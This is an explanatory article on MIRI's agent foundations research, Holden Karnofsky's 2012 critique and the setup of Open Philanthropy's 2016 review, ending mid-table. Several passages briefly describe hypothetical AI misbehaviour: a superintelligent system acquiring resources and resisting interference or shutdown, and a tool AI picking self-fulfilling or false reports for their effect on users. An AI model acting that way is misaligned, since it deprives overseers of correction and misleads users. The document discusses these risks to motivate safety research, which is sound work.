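# How funders reviewed MIRI's agent foundations research, and why MIRI later stopped it

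## MIRI, its funder, and the agent foundations research agenda

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which from 2013 worked mainly on mathematics that it hoped would help make future artificial intelligence safe. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned a technical review of some of MIRI's papers. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the research direction was unlikely to help much, but still gave it $500,000. MIRI later ended its research programmes one by one and turned to policy and public communication. The criticism came before this change but did not necessarily cause it.

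### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good). For several years MIRI mostly wrote for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and helped run the Singularity Summit, an annual conference held from 2006 to 2012.

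The institute changed its name because Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired the Summit in December 2012, and the institute agreed as part of the deal to stop using a name so similar to the buyer's. In announcing the change, MIRI (2013) said the new name also suited its growing emphasis on technical research. By then it had handed its work on teaching rationality to another nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality, and only research was left. In *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013), a note on its new website, MIRI described this as a shift away from "movement-building".

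The research had begun a little earlier, in November 2012, when four people spent eight days at what MIRI (2013) later counted as its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection. They were Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google, and Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley. Four years later, Christiano was one of the technical advisers Open Philanthropy asked to assess MIRI's work.

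By 2016, the risk from advanced AI was one of several fields in which Open Philanthropy made grants. Its staff had talked informally with MIRI for years, and the page explaining its 2016 grant credited those conversations with helping to make AI a priority. Relations had not always been easy, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, had published a critique of MIRI in 2012. The funder already agreed with MIRI that the problem was important, but it did not know whether MIRI's approach was any good. Since 2013 that approach had consisted largely of definitions and theorems, so Open Philanthropy had to find someone who could understand them to decide whether to fund more of the work.

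### What the agenda proposed

MIRI published its research agenda on 23 December 2014 as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* and renamed it *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* in July 2016. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) start from the worry that a system much more capable than people would acquire resources and resist interference, since both help with almost any goal. They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

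MIRI's agent foundations agenda divides the work of building an aligned AI system into three parts. The first, called highly reliable agent design (HRAD), is finding a design that dependably pursues whatever objectives it has, even in situations its programmers never imagined. The second is making the system tolerate human mistakes, so that, for example, it neither resists being switched off nor schemes to be switched off. The third is giving it the right goals. HRAD took up the largest share of the agenda because MIRI's researchers thought it had the most questions that could be worked on immediately. All the work that Open Philanthropy sent to its reviewers or advisers was HRAD research.

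Soares and Fallenstein argue for doing this work with pencil and paper, years before anyone could build such a machine. They begin with an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator circuit. The algorithm turned the tracks of the circuit board into a crude radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have revealed that solution. They argue that if a simple search can do this, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of what a far more capable system will do outside them, so researchers also need a formal account of why the system should work.

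Their model for such an account comes from chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described the ideal solution, which is to lay out the tree of all possible continuations and work backwards from the ends. Nobody can do this for a full game because the tree is far too large, but programmers can use it to understand what a practical shortcut should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the equivalent for general intelligence. The analogy expresses their goal well, but it assumes that intelligence, like chess, has a compact ideal description, which the critics later doubted.

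### Four open problems

The four problems in the HRAD part of the agenda all arise from dropping a convenient assumption in the standard theory of rational agents.

**Naturalized induction** is the problem of how an agent should make predictions about a world that contains it. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that receives a stream of bits and guesses the next one. It considers every computer program that might be producing the stream, gives more weight to shorter programs, and throws out those that the data contradict. None of its hypotheses can include the predictor itself, because it is uncomputable and every hypothesis is computable. A real machine, however, is part of the world it models. A robot predicting a room's temperature, for example, has to account for the heat from its own processor, and somebody can unplug it. Soares and Fallenstein ask what the set of possible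 worlds looks like for such a machine, and which of those worlds should count as simple. A related problem concerns goals. If a machine is told to make diamond, defined as an arrangement of atoms, what should it look for once its best physics no longer has atoms as basic objects?

**Decision theory** is hard to apply when an agent is a deterministic program. To choose well, the agent should compare what would happen under each action, but it will take only one of them, and it is unclear what "would happen" means for the others. The agenda's example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Suppose each player scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector scores 3 and the other scores 0. Under standard causal reasoning, each player treats the copy's move as fixed because nothing the player does can physically affect it. If the copy cooperates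 with probability $p$, the expected score is $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$ for defecting and $2p$ for cooperating, so defecting is better by one point for any $p$. Both copies therefore defect and score 1. But identical programs must make identical moves, so the only possible outcomes were 2 each for cooperating or 1 each for defecting.

Adding a rule that copies make the same move is easy, but defining a copy is hard. Soares and Fallenstein ask about an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that matches the agent's behaviour only 98% of the time. They also report some progress. In 2014, a group including Bárász and Christiano showed that programs that can read each other's source code, and base their moves on what they can prove about each other, can sometimes cooperate in a single round without becoming exploitable.

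**Logical uncertainty** is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but take too much computation to work out. For example, nobody has computed the digit of pi at position $10^{100}$, so a sensible person gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because it describes a reasoner who has already drawn every consequence of its beliefs. The definition of pi and the rules of arithmetic determine the digit. If it is 7, anyone certain of the definition must give 7 a probability of 1, because any other digit would lead to a contradiction, and contradictions have probability zero. If it is not 7, they must give 7 a probability of 0.

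Solving the problem requires a general rule for producing probabilities like 1/10. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, a post by Soares from April 2016, gives two requirements for this rule. It should learn from frequencies, so that a reasoner who has seen each digit appear about equally often in pi considers each about equally likely at a distant position. It should also respect logical relations between claims before it can prove the claims themselves. For example, the probabilities that a certain program outputs an odd number and that it outputs an even number should never add to more than 1, even if nobody has run the program. By then MIRI had a method for each requirement, in two of the papers sent to the funder's reviewers. The methods did not combine, and the post leaves open whether any single algorithm could satisfy both requirements.

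MIRI treated this problem as more basic than the others. A robot inside the world is smaller than the world and cannot compute everything that follows from its own world model. An agent facing a copy of itself has to consider both "my program outputs cooperate" and "my program outputs defect", one of which is mathematically false.

**Vingean reflection**, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, concerns an agent that builds a successor smarter than itself, or rewrites itself into one. The parent cannot check in advance everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor on general grounds, and the natural one is that the successor reasons as the parent does and the parent reasons soundly. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares wanted to make sure that an agent's reasoning about its future versions is reliable.

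Agents that rely on formal proof do not have this natural ground. Suppose parent and successor both use a system of axioms $T$ that includes ordinary arithmetic, and the successor takes an action only after proving in $T$ that the action is safe. The parent can see that any action the successor takes will have such a proof. To conclude that the action is safe, it must also prove that "if $T$ proves this action safe, then it is safe." By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $A$, then $A$" only when it can already prove $A$. So the parent can take this step only for actions whose safety it could have proved without the successor, and it can never give blanket approval. If $T$ could prove the step for every sentence, it could prove it for "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of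 this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

The parent system can safely trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation in a line of improving machines can prove less than the one before. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that the problem may be an artefact of formal logic, with little bearing on machines that reason with probabilities. They reply that many of the same obstacles had already appeared in early attempts at probabilistic logic. That is a reason to keep looking, but it is far from showing that a practical system would ever meet the problem, since people mostly manage without being able to prove themselves consistent.

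### Why MIRI thought this would help

Although much of MIRI's research involved proofs, Soares (2016), by then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that building AI out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal", and that practical advanced systems would almost certainly not run on logic. He explained that MIRI used logic because it is the main tool mathematics has for stating claims like "this program outputs 7". The simplest way to study a reasoner who is unsure what programs do is to write such claims as logical sentences and look for a sensible way to assign them probabilities. MIRI would use a better tool if one came along.

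Soares's end goal was a principled understanding of how an AI system does its abstract reasoning. His precedent was probability theory, which engineers use to design and analyse learning systems that do not carry out the ideal calculations. He expected a theory of reasoning under limited computing power to be useful in the same way. This goal also explains MIRI's unusual method of choosing problems. Rather than starting from an imagined disaster and working back to a remedy, its researchers mostly imagined designing an aligned system with unrealistically large resources, such as a computer the size of Jupiter, and worked on whatever they still did not know how to do.

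Soares traced most of his disagreement with the funder's advisers to two questions. He thought aligning a smarter-than-human system would be very hard without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and he was more hopeful than they were that basic research could change what kind of powerful AI arrives first. Reading MIRI's papers could not settle either question. A reviewer could admire every proof and still expect the builders of advanced AI to go ahead without the theory.

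Another worry was that the theory would speed up AI in general. Soares and Fallenstein concede that progress on decision theory or logical uncertainty might do this, but reply that it would help much more with aligned systems. They argue that people could probably reach superintelligence using heuristics they barely understood, but could not then make it safe. This argument rests on the same judgement about how necessary understanding is, so it will not persuade anyone who rejects that judgement.

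Even sympathetic readers found it hard to say how the theory was supposed to apply to real AI systems. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) reviewed years of published and informal discussion and found four separate arguments for HRAD. The most modest is that the work sheds some light on topics relevant to safety. A stronger one, which they attribute to several people at MIRI, is that researchers have little hope of aligning anything until they are less confused about what reasoning and agency are. MIRI calls this reduction in confusion "deconfusion", and its proponents compare attempting alignment now to planning a Moon rocket before anyone has invented calculus. The other two arguments depend on a precise theory, either one good enough to build a safe agent from scratch or one that could predict the behaviour of any agent. Rice and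 Manheim found no one at MIRI who had argued for the theory that predicts any agent, and they noted that proponents sometimes mixed the arguments or left it unclear which they meant. This mattered for evaluating the work, because a paper that brings researchers no closer to building a safe agent may still make them less confused, and it is much harder to say what failing at that would look like.

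### Why the work was hard to judge

Open Philanthropy said MIRI's research was hard to evaluate because MIRI was not part of mainstream academia, its priorities were unusual, and its papers did not always belong to a single academic subfield. The funder could also think of few people who clearly had the background to assess the work. Philosophers actively study decision theory, for example, but Rice and Manheim point out that they mostly compare two established theories, while the HRAD work was almost entirely about a third, newer one. Rice and Manheim concluded that none of the disciplines HRAD draws on had embraced it or fully evaluated it.

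MIRI was partly responsible for the shortage of qualified reviewers. Soares and Fallenstein deliberately picked problems that few others were studying, because they expected extra effort to count for more there. Soares described the best results as "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". This is a reasonable way to choose research topics, but it leaves few people able to referee the work. When an expert from a neighbouring field is unimpressed by such a paper, a funder has trouble telling whether the expert misunderstood it or the paper has little value. People who did know the work well tended to have ties to the researchers. Christiano had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers and was the most optimistic of them about MIRI, but he had also collaborated with its researchers. Soares said that the choice of problems depended on mathematical intuitions that were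 very hard to pass on. He hoped that these would become easier to judge as MIRI built up a record of solving problems or failing to.

By the time Open Philanthropy made its decision, MIRI had a second line of work. On 4 May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced that half its research team would spend most of the next year or more on a new machine learning agenda, which it published that July. The agenda listed eight research problems. One was how to make a system learn cautious concepts, so that a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty assumes the cat is not food, even if nobody has ever told it so. MIRI meant this work for the case where advanced AI comes fairly soon and descends from existing techniques, whereas its agent foundations work did not depend on when or how advanced AI would come. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought agent foundations especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning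 produced transformative AI within twenty years, so the new agenda addressed their main doubt. But there was almost nothing yet to read, and Open Philanthropy did not review it in any depth.

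## Holden Karnofsky's 2012 critique and how the institute responded

Four years before the funder's review, Holden Karnofsky argued publicly that donors should not give to the institute. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that people had repeatedly asked to assess the Singularity Institute, MIRI's name at the time. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that he did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for donors, though he planned to attend that year's Singularity Summit and was open to changing his mind (GiveWell 2010). In 2011 he debated the question with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute (GiveWell 2011). Tallinn hoped for inventions such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky replied that some of this work was a bit like designing Facebook before the Internet was in use.

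On 11 May 2012, Karnofsky published his full critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky 2012). He said that GiveWell would not recommend the institute and that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than giving it. He posted the critique only on LessWrong, a discussion forum where the institute had many supporters. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had commented on a draft, as had Dario Amodei, who later advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's papers. Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words of the institute's official reply.

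### The case against the institute's plan

Karnofsky criticised a plan that predated the agent foundations agenda. As he understood it, the institute expected someone to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine far more intelligent than people in every relevant way, perhaps within 20 to 100 years. The machine would maximise a utility function, which assigns a score to every possible outcome, and nobody could stop it. The institute therefore wanted a theory of how to write a "Friendly" utility function, one reasonably in line with what people want.

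Karnofsky put the chance that such a machine would lead to disaster above 90%, even if the institute had a formal argument that its design was Friendly and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, that cryptographers often prove a scheme secure and then discover a mistake in the proof or in their definition of security. Karnofsky added that the programmers might state their values correctly and find that those values led to catastrophe, or that the machine might have a model of the world whose flaws appeared only after it had changed its surroundings. By the institute's own reasoning, any such error could be fatal, and nobody would have run an experiment first.

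Two years later, Soares and Fallenstein started from a similar worry about untested situations and concluded that researchers need theory. Karnofsky had thought theory without tests was so unreliable that people should look for a way to keep testing.

Karnofsky proposed "tool" AI and gave Google Maps as an example. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. He described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action $A$ would maximise some parameter $P$, given a fixed set of data $D$. A tool then displays a summary of $A$, its likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries $A$ out. Because a tool isn't instructed to maximise $P$ in the world, Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to be deceptive. He distinguished this from an "Oracle", by which he took the institute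 to mean an agent with its own goals that people had locked in a box.

Karnofsky thought tools should be the default picture of AGI, since most software already worked as a tool. He also thought a very capable tool could help people work out how to build a safe agent, which might make all earlier Friendliness theory redundant. It bothered him that the institute had published almost nothing on the idea. He argued that by treating agents as inevitable, the institute was promoting something more dangerous than ordinary software development.

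Karnofsky also thought the institute's scenario required too many things to go a particular way. Specialised programs might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. Or there might be no separate problem of Friendliness to solve. For example, programmers judged Siri, Apple's voice assistant, by whether it was helpful, so making it more intelligent and making it do what people wanted were in practice much the same job. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or close to nonsensical. He therefore estimated overall that the institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect on the risk of extinction would be to increase it.

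Karnofsky listed other common doubts, such as whether AGI was near and whether a hostile one would bother to attack people, but said he would find the institute's case strong if these were the only objections. He also thought reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause for donors, and advised those who cared about it to set money aside for a future organisation.

### Doubts about the organisation

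The rest of the critique concerned the institute's competence. Karnofsky said that it had published an enormous amount of argument without clearly answering his basic objections, and that it lacked the endorsements he would expect for such important claims. Supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he suspected from their talks that neither agreed with the institute's specific views.

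He also complained that the institute avoided tests of itself. It had few measurable goals and had not attempted anything that outsiders would recognise as an achievement, such as a commercially useful invention. Its staff and supporters nevertheless seemed to believe that they were unusually rational. Karnofsky had read and enjoyed most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, but he thought they were no better evidence that Yudkowsky was rational than good essays on basketball would be that he could play it well. The staff also spent most of their time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendliness. In 2009 the institute lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080. Karnofsky thought it had not explained the loss satisfactorily in public.

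Some supporters told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, given the stakes. He rejected this as "Pascal's Mugging", an argument in which a large enough prize is supposed to justify a bet however unlikely it is to pay off. But he noted that the institute's leading figures rejected the argument too. Muehlhauser replied that the probability of success was not tiny.

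### What the institute conceded

Muehlhauser accepted much of the criticism of the organisation. After reading the draft, he wrote that some of Karnofsky's complaints were correct, especially those about past competence, and that the rest were incorrect but the institute had not answered them "in clear argumentative writing". In his longer reply he agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague and said that it had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He thought its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their rationality. On the theft, he reported that the institute had won judgments against two former employees and recovered several thousand dollars, and that at least three staff members now checked its accounts regularly.

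He defended the time spent on other activities. Until recently, he said, the institute had too little money and too few interested people to assemble a research team, which would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians. He saw building a movement as the way to get both. He also thought that developing commercial products to prove the staff's ability would mostly distract them.

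In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky also admitted that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it, and that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either. He said the institute had lasted long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because donors kept funding it. This is a fair point against Karnofsky's advice to withhold money, since with less funding the institute might have had no chance to improve. But Muehlhauser doubted that the improvements had needed much money. When he telephoned the institute's advisers after his appointment, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

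### The dispute over tool AI

The institute conceded very little on the substance of AI risk. Muehlhauser agreed that building a Friendly AI was very hard, but said this counted against the institute only if there was a safer alternative. Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that careful people would fail more than 90% of the time. He argued that human values are complicated, but not infinitely so. He also denied expecting a proof to guarantee safety. The proof was meant to show that a machine's goals would stay stable while it rewrote itself, and the programmers would still have to choose the right goals.

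Yudkowsky replied that the tool proposal sounded safe only when described in English. He argued that a program could not score every possible plan, so it would have to search selectively, and its answer would depend on how it searched as well as on what the user wanted. It would also have to explain its answer, and users would soon be trusting its advice without being able to check it. If a chess computer recommends a move, its full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a machine proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted.

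The obvious remedy, making the program choose explanations that people understand, creates another problem. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine reports that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and dies by suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. A program that scored its reports by their accuracy could favour self-fulfilling predictions, and one that scored them by how well things turned out for the user could favour useful falsehoods.

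These examples do not quite match the program Karnofsky defined. In each, the machine chooses its report for its effect on the reader, whereas Karnofsky's tool maximises nothing when it displays its results. Yudkowsky's better point is that a simple display may not be enough, because somebody or something has to select a few intelligible facts from billions, and a program that selects them by how people respond is again optimising its effect on people. This seems right for plans beyond human understanding, but it does not show that a tool is as dangerous as an agent. People could refuse plans they did not understand and try out small ones first. They would lose some of the benefit but keep the chance to notice mistakes. Even a commenter who argued the institute's side did not completely deny that tools and agents differed in safety.

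To make the disagreement more precise, Karnofsky sketched how someone might turn AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, into a safe tool. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only its own sensory input, using a vast collection of programs that might represent the world as atoms, as quantum fields or in some way nobody would recognise. Its users would not know which part of the model stood for the things they cared about, so they could not ask what a plan would do to those things. (The agenda's question about the diamond-making machine comes from the same difficulty.) Karnofsky replied that programmers had repeatedly built usable interfaces for software that does not "think" as people do. Yudkowsky doubted that this would carry over to much more complex systems, and noted that the program that won a Netflix prize for recommending films blended 107 algorithms and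 was already hard to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had understood it well enough to improve it, and asked for real cases in which the tool approach had failed. This was the most useful part of the exchange because it moved the argument from definitions to whether people can read the internal model of a powerful system, though neither man had the evidence to settle that question.

Karnofsky and the institute also disagreed about whether people would keep building tools rather than agents. Yudkowsky observed that much software already acts without asking. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and a trading program places orders in microseconds, because waiting for a person isn't worth the delay. Muehlhauser added that if six teams carefully built tools, a seventh could still build an agent. They were right about the incentives, since companies have built language models that answer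 questions and then connected them to software that lets them act. But Karnofsky had anticipated the argument. He wrote that a team reckless enough to release an agent for the sake of power would probably not slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This remedy is closer to the policy work MIRI took up much later than to the mathematics it was about to begin.

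Yudkowsky's remaining argument was that the institute's work would be useful either way, since a safe planning machine and a safe agent would need almost the same specialists. But he would put less emphasis on the mathematics of reflection if people could be sure of avoiding self-modification. That topic became one of the four problems in the 2014 agenda. Muehlhauser used the same argument about specialists against the charge that the scenario was too specific, saying their job included judging which research would stay relevant as AI changed. The argument is a reasonable case for having experts on AI risk but a weaker one for funding this institute, because Karnofsky also complained that its staff had not shown they were those experts.

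### What changed afterwards

The institute had begun to reform before the critique appeared. Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, the development director, had joined in September 2011, and Karnofsky mentioned a new strategic plan and monthly progress reports. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a discussion of the organisational complaints, quotes a LessWrong reader who said the institute had "already agreed with most of the stuff on organizational problems" before Karnofsky wrote. Muehlhauser said much the same. Karnofsky may still have influenced the institute earlier, because he had raised the lack of endorsements and feedback with its representatives in 2011. The critique did lead the institute to write out its position on tool AI at length for the first time.

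Over the following year, the institute dropped its other activities to focus on technical research and renamed itself MIRI. This brought its work much closer to what Karnofsky had asked for, but its announcement of the new name gave other reasons, so there is little basis for crediting him with the change. He continued to ask about the institute's work. In October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he asked who was doing what. Muehlhauser told him that Paul Christiano was developing the mathematics from the 2012 workshop, and Yudkowsky said that his own next task was to describe open problems as quickly as possible.

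### Karnofsky changes his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell. That September he explained how his views had changed in a blog post, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. A longer document behind the post, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, listed the importance of AI risk, particularly of aligning an AI's values; the potential of people and ideas in effective altruism; and how much weight metrics and "feedback loops" deserve in judging an idea. In 2012 he had cited the lack of feedback loops in criticizing the institute.

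In 2012 Karnofsky had guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying about the risk from AI and did not bother to argue with those who raised it. He thought the difference between tools and agents was probably one of those reasons. He abandoned the guess after he got to know AI researchers better, saw how they and others received Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and heard reports of a safety conference in Puerto Rico. He also recalled that for some time he had thought Pascal's Mugging was his main disagreement with most of MIRI's supporters.

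Karnofsky had come to share MIRI's view of the problem, but this did not mean that Yudkowsky had won the argument about tools. The evidence Karnofsky cited came mostly from outside MIRI. Still, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI some of the credit for its interest in AI, so the people he had criticised had some influence on him. It was still unclear whether their research would help solve the problem.

Muehlhauser could accept Karnofsky's points about accounts, endorsements and unclear writing without changing his beliefs about AI, and he was already acting on many of those points. Accepting the points about tools or the usefulness of Friendliness theory would have meant doubting the reason for the institute's work, and its leaders did not change their position on either. By comparison, the 2016 reviewers looked almost entirely at the research.

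## How the 2016 review was set up and what MIRI predicted

Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether solving MIRI's agent foundations problems would reduce the risks from advanced AI, and how much progress MIRI had made on them. Nick Beckstead, its program officer for scientific research, led the investigation, and Daniel Dewey, its program officer for AI risk, did much of the work of evaluating the research. They relied mainly on detailed reviews of individual papers.

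### The papers and the reviewers

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, addresses the problem of a machine trusting its successor. HOL is a logic that proof-checking software uses. The paper describes a program that uses HOL to reason, to a limited depth, about HOL's own proofs.

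The other four concerned logical uncertainty. *Inductive Coherence* gave a method for respecting logical relations between claims, and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* gave one for learning from frequencies. In April 2016, MIRI could not yet combine the two. Vadim Kosoy's *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft, tried to define the best estimate an algorithm can make with limited computing time. The last result, logical induction, came out of attempts to combine the first two methods, and MIRI had not yet written it up.

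Open Philanthropy had two of its technical advisers review each of the four papers. MIRI (2016) listed the advisers and their affiliations as Christopher Olah (Google Brain), Dario Amodei (OpenAI), Paul Christiano (UC Berkeley) and Jacob Steinhardt (Stanford). Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student as external reviewers. Only one external reviewer assessed the HOL paper because Open Philanthropy had trouble finding people with the right background. No outsider reviewed the logical induction result because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. MIRI instead presented the result in person to Dewey and Christiano, who each wrote a review.

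| Work (the funder's numbering) | External reviews | Internal reviews | Reviews published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2. *Optimal Predictors* | 2 | 2 | none |
| 3. *Inductive Coherence* | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning* | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5. Logical induction | none | 2 (Dewey and Christiano) | none |

The external reviews in the table add up to seven, while Open Philanthropy gives the number of external reviewers as eight.

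Open Philanthropy published some of the reviews in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). These cover only Papers 1, 3 and 4, because the other two works were unpublished. Three of the four advisers allowed Open Philanthropy to publish their reviews, which is presumably why Papers 3 and 4 are each missing one internal review.

Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, especially how it was supposed to make advanced AI safer, and spoke many times with MIRI's staff. When the reviews were finished, he, Beckstead, Holden Karnofsky and the technical advisers met for a day to discuss the quality and relevance of the research. Beckstead separately asked MIRI about its management, staffing and budget.

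This was a lot of work for a $500,000 grant, but one half of the review drew on a narrower group of people than the other. Open Philanthropy used the academics only to help judge MIRI's progress. Its view of whether the research mattered for AI safety came from the four advisers and its own staff. The advisers and two other researchers had recently written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out safety problems for machine learning systems, and Open Philanthropy had already said it wanted to fund work related to the paper. The advisers were a small group with a shared research direction, and they discussed their reviews with each other. One of them added an update to a review after talking to the other reviewers. Their judgement may still have been right, and Christiano at least knew MIRI's work well.

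### What the reviewers had to answer

On their form, the external reviewers first had to summarize the paper's questions and conclusions. They then had to say who else was working on similar questions, what the paper would add to existing knowledge if correct, whether its argument was sound, and whether it built on the right earlier work. They also had to judge whether the results were significant, whether the methods might lead to more such results, and whether the paper was clear enough for others to build on.

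None of these questions mentioned AI risk. Beckstead had told MIRI in advance that he wanted the academics to judge only what he expected they could. So they rated significance by how much the results improved understanding of "reasoning under deductive limitations", which gives rise to logical uncertainty.

Another question was "How hard would it be for someone else to derive results like these?" The form gave two sample answers: a graduate student in the reviewer's department could make comparable progress in about a month, or only a few people in the field could do it in six months. Three of the five published external reviews contain an estimate. One reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* left the question blank, and the other said they could not judge.

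Both sample answers assumed that the student or expert was already working on MIRI's problem, so they would measure only how hard the proof was, not the value of posing the problem. This put MIRI at a disadvantage, since Soares thought its best results were easy ones that nobody else had looked for. It was still a fair question for a funder to ask, because academics can estimate how long a proof would take them much more easily than they can judge whether an unfamiliar problem was worth finding.

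The advisers' form focused on safety. Advisers had to say what obstacle to safe AI MIRI hoped to overcome, whether it was real and important, how much the paper would help if it was, and whether other approaches or people were better placed to overcome it. They also had to list the most likely ways the work could turn out to be relevant or irrelevant to "the safety of future ML systems". Finally, they had to compare the work with other approaches to developing safe AI, considering how likely it was to be relevant and how important it would be if it was.

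The phrase "future ML systems" implied that advanced AI would be built with machine learning, although MIRI meant its agent foundations work to be useful however advanced AI was developed. The wording probably did little harm, because the advisers could reply that AI might develop differently, and some did. But answering the form required them to forecast the future of AI as much as to review a paper, so advisers who understood a theorem equally well could reasonably give different answers.

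### How MIRI and the funder chose the papers

At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured work by newer staff, because the funder wanted to know whether an additional researcher was likely to contribute anything valuable. It also wanted to avoid confusion or conflicts of interest over MIRI's older work, some of which Christiano might have helped write.

Both reasons make sense for a funder deciding whether to pay for more researchers, but they produced a narrow sample. Scott Garrabrant, whom MIRI had hired after August 2015, was the first author of Papers 3 and 4, and the fifth result grew out of them. Four of the five works dealt with one problem in the agenda, logical uncertainty. None was mainly about decision theory, although Soares considered MIRI's work on it some of its most interesting. The review was therefore better evidence about new researchers' work on logical uncertainty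 than about the whole agenda.

The selection also differed from MIRI's own list. Soares told Beckstead that he had counted *Inductive Coherence* and the online learning paper as one result, and that his top five had included *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein. The review counted the first two papers separately and left out the third. Separating them mattered because MIRI found the online learning paper exciting mostly in combination with *Inductive Coherence*, but the external reviewers filled in a separate form for each.

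The grain of truth problem comes from game theory. Suppose a player learns about opponents by starting with a set of possible strategies and dropping those that don't fit the opponents' behavior. This works only if the set contains the strategy the opponents are using, which is the "grain of truth". If the opponents are learning in the same way, their best strategies may be too complicated to be in anyone's set. "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" constructs a set that does contain them. The problem is close to the agenda's problem of naturalized induction, in which a predictor cannot include itself among its own hypotheses, so leaving the paper out narrowed the sample further.

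MIRI thought its work would have been received better if the review had included this paper. Soares told Beckstead that reviewers would probably find it a fair bit more impressive than Papers 1 or 2. In a comment on Soares's post *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* (2016), Rob Bensinger of MIRI said that Open Philanthropy had excluded the only paper on the list that MIRI had written with academic publication and outreach in mind. The paper appeared that year at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, which the post describes as a top venue.

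Open Philanthropy gave only general reasons for its selection, saying that it was interested in newer staff and wanted to avoid joint work with Christiano. The first reason does not explain well why it left this paper out, since Taylor was a recent hire. The second is more plausible, because the paper relied on reflective oracles, a tool Fallenstein and Taylor had described in a 2015 paper with Christiano. If that was the reason, Open Philanthropy gave up what was probably MIRI's best chance of a good external review to keep Christiano, one of its advisers, from judging work based on his own. A better review would have improved the picture of MIRI's technical ability but done little to show that its agenda mattered for AI safety.

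### What Soares expected the reviewers to say

Before sending out the papers, Beckstead asked Soares and Yudkowsky for the probabilities that reviewers would find each paper "good", "bad" or "meh", or would not know what it was. He thought these predictions might help him interpret the reviews. He also invited them to say if the exercise was a waste of time and to suggest something better.

Soares gave these forecasts for the external reviewers:

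| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% |
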